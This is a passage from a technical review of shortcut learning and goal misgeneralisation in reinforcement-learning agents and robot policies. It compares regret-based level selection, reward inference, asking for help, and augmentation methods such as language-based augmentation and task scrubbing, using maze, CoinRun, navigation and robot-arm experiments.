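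Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimator, *max-latest*, subtracts the current policy's average return in a level from the highest return the agent has achieved there. The other, *oracle-latest*, replaces that highest return with the true maximum, which a program calculates from the maze. With a single piece of cheese, the program only has to find the shortest path. With several keys and chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting them. Few realistic environments would allow this calculation, so *oracle-latest* shows what better regret estimation could achieve.

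### What the mazes showed

All three tasks used mazes of 13 by 13 squares. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal was to reach the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal was to reach a dish that usually lay in the same square as the cheese, and reaching either one ended the episode. In Keys and Chests, most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, while the distinguishing mazes had ten keys and three chests. The experimenters varied α, the share of distinguishing mazes, from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents at 0% and 100%.

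| Task | Share needed with random sampling | Regret-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | every version worked at 1%, and some below that |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | worked at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | worked at lower shares with exact regret; ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling |

Agents that failed were still skilled. They did well in ordinary mazes, but in mazes that separated the intended goal from the shortcut, they went to the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys.

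ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every positive share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to one in 100,000. By an estimate from the training settings, ACCEL generated about 1.5 million random cheese mazes per run, so only about 15 would have been distinguishing at the lowest share. Random sampling at a 10% share would have supplied about 150,000. ACCEL needed so few because it kept them and made more like them.

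The comparison gave each method the same number of training steps, but regret-based methods also had to run the agent in levels it didn't train on. In the two cheese tasks, this raised the time per run from about 40 minutes to 80. With extra training in Cheese on a Dish, random sampling with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped producing the failure after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods had after 200 million.

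When the experimenters placed the cheese in each of 122 squares of one maze, some agents trained on high-regret levels still failed to collect it from certain squares.

### When the search misses the right levels

ACCEL's failure in Keys and Chests shows that the method depends on an accurate regret estimate. Suppose an agent in a maze with ten keys and three chests opens one chest each time and has never opened more. Its best return so far equals its current return, so the estimated regret is zero. A perfect agent would open all three chests, so the true regret is close to 2. Chests are scarce in the mazes that matter here, and an agent is unlikely to open them all by luck. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility made things worse by giving it more freedom to follow a biased estimate.

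Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a follow-up on regret estimation, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They trained agents in mazes with a locked door and a key. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore the key and walk to the goal, but in a small minority the door blocks the way. Agents trained with prioritised level replay did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key when the method used either of two standard regret estimators, one of them a close relative of max-latest.

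The new estimator takes roughly the highest value the critic predicted along the agent's path and subtracts the reward the agent earned afterwards. If the critic predicts 0.2 at the start and 0.8 once the agent holds the key, but the agent then earns nothing, the estimate is about 0.8. Prioritised level replay did much better with this estimator. In larger mazes, however, random generation produced too few useful levels. A second network that built the maze as the agent explored it did best there, but took about four times as long to train.

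The new estimator might suit the cheese mazes, where a critic that predicts reward at the corner would be wrong in the levels that matter, those with the cheese elsewhere. But Mead and colleagues tested whether agents could use keys, not which goal they had learned. They also set the score to zero for any level that the agent never solves, to avoid spending training time on impossible levels.

*Frontier Learning* (2026), which applies regret-based selection to language models that solve reasoning problems, does the same. A problem that the model solves in two attempts out of eight gets a regret of 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and a problem it never solves gets 0. This is a sensible way to use computing time, but it makes shortcut rules harder to find, because a solvable level in which the rule always fails gets the same regret as an impossible one.

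### What the designer still has to supply

An advantage of regret-based training over adding counterexamples by hand is that nobody needs to know the proxy goal in advance. But the method assumes that levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one are available for training, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

When α was zero, neither prioritised level replay nor the main version of ACCEL could find a distinguishing level, because there were none to store or copy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random square, or changed whether keys or chests were scarce. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels even at α = 0. The designer still had to make the cheese movable, but didn't have to know that its position mattered. That requirement is much easier to meet in a simulator where almost anything can move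 than in a setting where the designer can't change the cue.

The reward must be correct in unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake. If the program behind the cheese mazes rewarded the mouse for reaching the top left square instead of the cheese, nobody would notice in ordinary training. In the distinguishing mazes, a mouse that went to the empty corner would earn full reward and so have zero regret, and the adversary would not select those mazes.

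*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests, as future work, treating the reward as uncertain too. The agent would minimise its worst-case regret over a range of possible correlations between the reward it is given and the true reward.

### Why no percentage carries over

It is tempting to look for a safe share of counterexamples. The studies in this report give very different figures.

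| Training task | Levels or questions in which the cue failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | 2%, coin anywhere | far fewer missed coins |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | nearly all, coin within the last 20% of the level | agents collected coins anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish, random sampling | about 1% | agents went to the cheese |
| Cheese in the Corner, random sampling | about 10% | agents went to the cheese |
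| Tagged questions for a language model, Yang and colleagues | 20% | the tag still caused needless searches, but not at 30% |

The clearest reason for the differences is that the share of distinguishing levels needed depends partly on how easily the network learns the cue. In another experiment with the dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the agent a stack of grids as its observation, with one grid for the cheese and six identical ones for the dish. The extra copies made the dish easier for the network to learn. With one grid for each object, agents were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Adding copies made random sampling much more likely to fail, although the mazes, the reward and the two goals had not changed. Regret-based selection found the distinguishing levels equally well however many copies there were.

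This fits the view that networks learn some features more readily than others, and means that a threshold measured for one pair of objects may be wrong for another. Brown and Young found that agents also keep preferences from goals they learned early, so the timing of counterexamples may matter as well as their number.

The penalty for following the cue matters too, as the difference between missed coins and needless web searches suggested. The number of counterexamples also matters, as well as their share of training. One percent of a long run may contain more counterexamples than 10% of a short one, which is probably why longer training helped a little with the dish.

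Counterexamples may also be too similar to ordinary levels. In a variant of Cheese in the Corner, the cheese in distinguishing mazes stayed within a limited region around the corner. Regret-based methods could still increase the share of these mazes in training, but the agents learned to find cheese anywhere only in some cases. Studies would therefore be more informative if they reported how performance changes across a range of shares, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, along with the number of counterexamples and the reward lost in each.

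### New levels without rewards

Sometimes a designer has new levels but no reward for them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, addressed this case with an algorithm called ACE. They first trained an agent in the usual way, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then placed the coin elsewhere in 50 levels and let the agent explore them without reward, recording its first 50 steps in each. The agent mostly moved right.

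ACE compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded moments from the original training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring picture for each and chose the coin function. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using that function as its reward.

The experimenters tested each agent in 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

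| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE without the human choice, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE with the human choice | 71.7% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin just by running into it, so the ordinary agent's 59.1% is weak evidence that it was looking for coins. ACE's gain of 16 points over that program is substantial, and in at least one level the agent turned back for a coin it had passed. But we can't tell how close ACE's 71.7% is to the best achievable score without the score of an agent trained with rewards on randomly placed coins.

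ACE is also proprietary, so the paper doesn't explain how it arrived at the two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues relate ACE to methods that train several models to agree on the labelled examples and disagree on new ones. Two candidates were enough in CoinRun, but an environment with dozens of possible cues could require many more, and a person would have to tell them apart by looking at pictures. The approach still needs levels in which the coin is away from the wall, but it drops one of the two assumptions behind regret-based training, that rewards are available in those levels.

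### Asking for help

If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin at the end of the level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with the coin moved, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

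In the first set of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure what to do, for instance when the probability of its most likely action was unusually low compared with training. All five versions improved the score, but the agents mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after passing the coin. They rarely asked when they came to the coin, although its position in the middle of the level was the only change from training.

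In a second set of methods, the agent asked for help when an observation was unusual, judged by either the image or the network's internal activity. These methods did better, but asking at random times worked about as well as they did, and clearly better than asking when unsure. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because they were spread throughout the level, so the expert could guide the agent before it passed the coin.

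The researchers also trained two networks directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help, to find out how much better a method could do. Both did far better than the other methods. The network that received the picture asked for help in 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The network that received only the first agent's internal activity asked in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one. It seemed to ask near ledges instead, where coins often lay.

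Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's internal activity probably didn't represent the coin. If so, an alarm that relies on this activity can't detect a misplaced coin. The evidence is indirect, and a better test would be to try to read the coin's position from the network's activity. Other agents may differ, since the maze agent trained with cheese in a five-by-five region had internal channels that marked where the cheese was.

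Random requests for help also did well in a broader comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, by Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025). They tested 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and performance usually fell far short of the best possible policy.

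The agent in this comparison had no access to an expert during training, so the experimenters tuned each method by having the trained agent act as the expert for a weaker copy of itself. This worked fairly well, and the main weakness was the simple rules the methods used to decide when to ask the expert. However, many of the new conditions were just harder versions of the training task, so the results are not specifically about misleading cues.

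A theoretical result is more encouraging. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent with access to a mentor can learn to do well even when some mistakes are permanent. Its total regret and its number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of steps it takes. If requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps but only 1,000 times in its first million.

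*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) guarantees that the total chance of a catastrophe goes to zero. This is stronger than guaranteeing a low average chance per step, since a risk of one in 1,000 per step makes a catastrophe almost certain over a million steps.

The result by Plaut and colleagues relies on the agent transferring what it has learned between similar situations. In practice, a shortcut rule could make this transfer go wrong. A network that doesn't represent the coin may not distinguish a level with the coin in the middle from the levels it has already mastered, in which case the agent would not ask for help.

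One way to avoid this problem is to train the agent to ask for help based on a record of when help was useful, instead of on its own uncertainty. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to do this using past interventions and the progress it had made on its own. The robot explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. It was meant to ask for help when navigation fails, which a supervisor can usually see. A robot that travels smoothly to the wrong place would be a harder test, because the record would include such cases only if someone had noticed them.

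## Can changing what the agent sees remove a visual shortcut?

Domain randomisation and the search for distinguishing levels both require a simulator that the designer can edit, which is hard to provide when the training houses are 3D scans of real buildings. The designer can instead change the images before they reach the policy, or the features that a network extracts from them. *Data augmentation* alters training inputs in ways that shouldn't change the right action. It could break the link between wall colour and room type even if every room in the simulator keeps its colour.

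### Looking for the sofa in a blue room

In object-goal navigation, an agent must find an object of a named type, such as a sofa, in an unfamiliar house. Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024), in *Language-Based Augmentation to Mitigate Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, deliberately built a shortcut based on wall colour into this task. In their simulated three-room houses, living rooms had blue walls, kitchens had red walls and bedrooms had green walls. Each house had one object of each target type, always in the same type of room, and objects of the same type looked identical. The researchers trained the agents in 20 houses and tested them in five new layouts.

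The agent was EmbCLIP, a leading method at the time. It passes each camera image through CLIP, a network already trained to match pictures with captions, and feeds the features to a recurrent network trained with a version of PPO. CLIP's weights stay fixed. To succeed, the agent must stop within a metre of the target, with the target in view.

In new houses with the familiar colours, the agent succeeded in 68% of episodes. When the experimenters repainted the target's room in another room's colour, success fell to 30%. The unusual combination of walls and furniture might alone explain this drop, so they also repainted other rooms in two ways. Deceptive changes gave a wrong room the colour that went with the target in training, while nondeceptive changes left no room with that colour.

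Deceptive changes did the most harm, yet they led to shorter episodes. When the bedroom and the living room swapped colours, the agent looked for the sofa in the blue bedroom. In another episode, it went to a green living room to find a bed and stopped when it saw the sofa. After a nondeceptive change, it explored much of the house before failing. The agent's preference for rooms with the learned colour is good evidence of a shortcut rule, because a confused agent would have no reason to prefer them.

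CLIP's features may have made the rule easy to learn. Hoftijzer and colleagues trained a small classifier to name the room from these features, using only pictures with the training colours. They tested it on pictures with other combinations of room and colour. Even when the pictures showed informative furniture, the classifier was right only 17% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It labelled 94% of green kitchens as bedrooms.

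### Repainting a room with words

The remedy that Hoftijzer and colleagues proposed, *language-based augmentation*, changes CLIP's features instead of the house.

1. The designer describes each variant of the cue in words, such as "a photo of a blue wall".
2. CLIP turns each description into a list of numbers, T. It gives similar lists to a picture and a matching caption, so T_blue − T_green should point from green walls towards blue ones.
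3. Three colours give six such differences. At each step, the method picks one at random and adds it to the features I of the current picture:

   I′ = I + α (T_i − T_j),

   where α sets the strength of the change.
4. It puts the features on a common scale and passes them to the recurrent network.

The method aims to make the features of a green bedroom resemble those of a red or blue one. However, only two of the six differences subtract green, while two add it and two don't change it. The method may therefore work less by changing the apparent wall colour than by adding noise, which makes the features that encode wall colour too unreliable to use.

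| Agent | Familiar colours | Target's room repainted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbCLIP, stronger design | 68% | 30% | 56% |
| EmbCLIP, simpler design | 45% | 14% | 69% |
| Simpler design with language-based augmentation | 39% | 30% | 23% |

Augmentation more than doubled the simpler agent's success rate after repainting, but lowered it by six points in houses with familiar colours. It added only two hours to 88 hours of GPU time. But the stronger design also succeeded 30% of the time after repainting, without augmentation. The relative drop makes the augmented agent look better than the success rates after repainting do, because that agent started from a lower score. Hoftijzer and colleagues used the simpler design because it feeds CLIP's final features directly to the recurrent network, where they are easy to alter.

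The room classifier also improved with augmentation, from 17% to 50% on pictures with furniture. For pictures of bare walls, floors and ceilings, an ideal classifier would have chosen each of the three rooms equally often, but this one mostly chose "kitchen".

### Repainting a house the agent already knows

In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) tested eight kinds of agent, each trained in a single simulated house. They then changed one aspect of the house's appearance at a time, keeping the floor plan, the target's position and the starting points the same. New materials on the walls, floors and ceilings lowered average success from 94% to 66%. New lighting, a new sky, added clutter or different furniture left it at 89% or higher.

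PPO agents trained with random shifts in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue did better than ordinary PPO agents under a new sky (87% against 75%) and when the target object looked different (78% against 58%). With new surfaces, both scored 59%. The shifts may not have helped there because changing the colours of the whole picture doesn't change a wall's texture or how the wall differs from the floor.

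Using features from pretrained image networks helped in some cases. PPO agents using features from DINOv2, a large image network, succeeded 72% of the time with new surfaces, and a planning agent using the same features reached 89%. But PPO agents using two other pretrained networks reached only 53% and 47%, less than those that learned their visual features from scratch.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have used the surfaces to work out where they were, because the target stayed in the same place throughout. A wall's colour is a useful landmark as long as it stays the same, so whether it is irrelevant depends on what the designer expects to change.

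### Robots trained on separate collections of demonstrations

Most of the remaining studies concern robot arms that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. They receive no reward and don't explore during training, so they can't discover that a cue has stopped working. Many are controlled by vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions and are much larger than the maze agents.

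The robot should take its task from the instruction, but it can often infer the task from the scene alone. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced this kind of failure to how researchers assemble training data in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings. Each dataset had little visual variety and hardly overlapped with the others. When they asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset, all three instead went to pick up a Coke can, a task from another.

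To explain why separate datasets create shortcuts, Xing and colleagues consider two equally large datasets. Let u be what matters for the task, such as the instruction, and v something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each dataset, u and v are independent, but the two datasets have no values of u or v in common. The strength of the link between u and v in the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

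4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of u and v within both datasets, measured as entropy in bits. With one instruction and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the link is 1, because the viewpoint reveals the instruction. With four equally common instructions and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link is 0.33. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset a recording came from, but it no longer determines which of the four instructions to follow.

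A second formula gives an upper limit on the link when the datasets overlap, and this limit falls to zero when they share all their values. The limit can be wrong if the shared values are much more common in one dataset than in the other, so the overlap has to be substantial to remove the link. Suppose both datasets contain both viewpoints and both instructions, but each uses its own viewpoint 99% of the time and, independently, its own instruction 99% of the time. The formula gives zero, although viewpoint and instruction still match in 98% of recordings.

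### What the controlled experiments varied

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas with a simulated arm that had to put a bowl on a plate. They used two datasets, each pairing a different range of viewpoints with a different set of bowl positions, and swapped the pairings in the tests. They varied the width of each range, the distance between the two ranges, the number of bowl positions and whether the two sets of positions were spatially mixed.

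More variety within the datasets and less separation between them generally reduced shortcuts in all three models tested, except that additional bowl positions didn't help the model that received no instructions. But when the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten, with a different one for each task, one model's success in the swapped tests fell to zero because every viewpoint now identified a task.

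The experimenters recorded 20 demonstrations of each of two tasks with a real robot arm, filming one task from the left and the other from the right. They fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot model, on these recordings and tested it with the viewpoints swapped. People watched videos of the tests and scored each attempt 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous case and 0 for none.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with swapped viewpoints |
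|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, filmed from both sides | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial views from the other side | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked even though the new demonstrations never showed either of the original tasks from the other viewpoint. Each viewpoint now appeared with two tasks, so the robot had to use the instruction to choose between them. A designer may therefore not need a counterexample for every task.

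The artificial views came from a network that redraws a scene from a new angle. In another test, Xing and colleagues cut objects out of the recordings, filled in the background and pasted in different objects. This also reduced shortcuts, in simulation and with a real arm. In simulation, though, they measured only whether the robot went for the right object, not whether it completed the task.

### Making the picture a less reliable guide to the task

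In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead of the recordings. Their method, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier that predicts from the image features which task the robot should perform. Training improves the classifier while also adjusting the visual part of the network to make the classifier fail. The image features that reveal the task keep changing, so the task becomes easier to identify from the instruction than from the image.

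They measured a *shortcut rate*, the percentage of all out-of-distribution episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the visual cue instead of the instruction. These episodes pair one task's instruction with the other task's cue. Each episode counts as a success, a shortcut or neither. A low shortcut rate therefore doesn't show that the robot completes the instructed task, since a robot that does nothing would score zero.

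The table shows results without and with scrubbing. The SmolVLA models are smaller than π0 and π0.5.

| Cue and model | Success with swapped cues | Shortcut rate | Success with training pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint, SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| Viewpoint, π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| Viewpoint, π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| Background colour, π0 | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
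| Background colour, π0.5 | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| Cup colour and background on a real robot, SmolVLA-V1 | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

Scrubbing worked well for most models, though the real-robot result comes from a single trained model. It was less dependable for π0.5, which still followed the viewpoint cue about 90% of the time in one of three training runs with that cue.

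SmolVLA didn't take the viewpoint shortcut even without scrubbing. SmolVLA-V1, which has the same design but an older vision-language network, took it in 45% of episodes after training on the same demonstrations. Like the results on colour and shape, this suggests that the choice of network affects which cue a policy learns.

The name "scrubbing" is slightly misleading, because the cue remains in the network. Gerigk and colleagues found that a simple classifier could still identify the task from the image features after training. Directly penalising the policy for attending to the image was less effective than scrubbing, and left π0 with a shortcut rate of 68%.

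### Following the words to the wrong place

A robot that relies more on the instruction may still not look for the object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved objects in familiar scenes and found that five of six robot models almost always reached for the place where the requested object had been in training. When they left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object, three models went to the place associated with the scene's original task. The other three usually went to where the newly requested object had been in training, so they had learned to use the words as a shortcut.

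One of these, π0.5, did have information about where the object was. Its attention to the image, driven by the object's name, followed the object to its new place. Blocking the direct path from the instruction to the actions raised the number of correct reaches from 29 to 64 out of 200, while blocking the path through the image reduced it to zero.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the path through the image and suppressed the direct one, without retraining the model. On one set of tasks with moved objects, π0.5's success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. An existing method that amplifies the effect of the whole instruction didn't help on these tasks, and for a can of soup it reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50.

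The tests of task scrubbing changed the cue but not the place where each instruction should send the robot, so a robot that had memorised one movement per instruction could have passed. A test that also moved the target would show whether the robot uses the image to find it.

### Erasing a feature the task needs

Every method in this section assumes that some feature is irrelevant. Hoftijzer and colleagues had to name the wall colours, and they tuned α for this particular shortcut. They acknowledge that ordinary randomisation might deal with wall colour in a simulator that is easy to modify. But they hope that descriptions can eventually address subtler patterns, such as pillows always being on beds.

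Xing and colleagues also knew which viewpoints and objects to vary in their own experiments, but they did not identify the cues that policies trained on the full Open X-Embodiment collection had learned to use.

Task scrubbing can be used without naming the cue, but it needs a label for each task. It aims to remove any visual sign of the task, and some of those signs may be useful, which could explain why success with the training pairings sometimes fell. Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength for each model partly by that model's success with swapped cues, which a designer couldn't measure without knowing the cue.

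A wrong guess about which visual features are irrelevant can leave a robot unable to use one it needs. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), a robot model trained with augmentation to cope with lighting changes succeeded in 89.8% of attempts with colour images and 90.5% with grey ones, while the success rate of a model trained without augmentation fell from 89.4% to 10.0%. The augmented model had learned to ignore colour, but the standard tests didn't reveal this because they rarely required the robot to distinguish objects of the same shape by colour.

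*RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) considers a robot whose correct action depends on the colour of a stove light. Randomising colours across the whole image can teach the robot to ignore the light. The method therefore recolours only selected objects, but the designer still has to know that the light matters.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a more automatic approach, which finds the pixels that most affect the agent's current decision and protects them from augmentation. But if the agent already chooses rooms by wall colour, those pixels will include the walls, and the method could protect the shortcut.

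Success rates in repainted houses don't measure whether an agent has lost a useful feature. None of the targets in the wall-colour experiment required the agent to recognise a colour, so an agent that could no longer distinguish colours could have done just as well. Asking the agent to find the red chair in a house that also has a blue one would test whether it can still tell colours apart.
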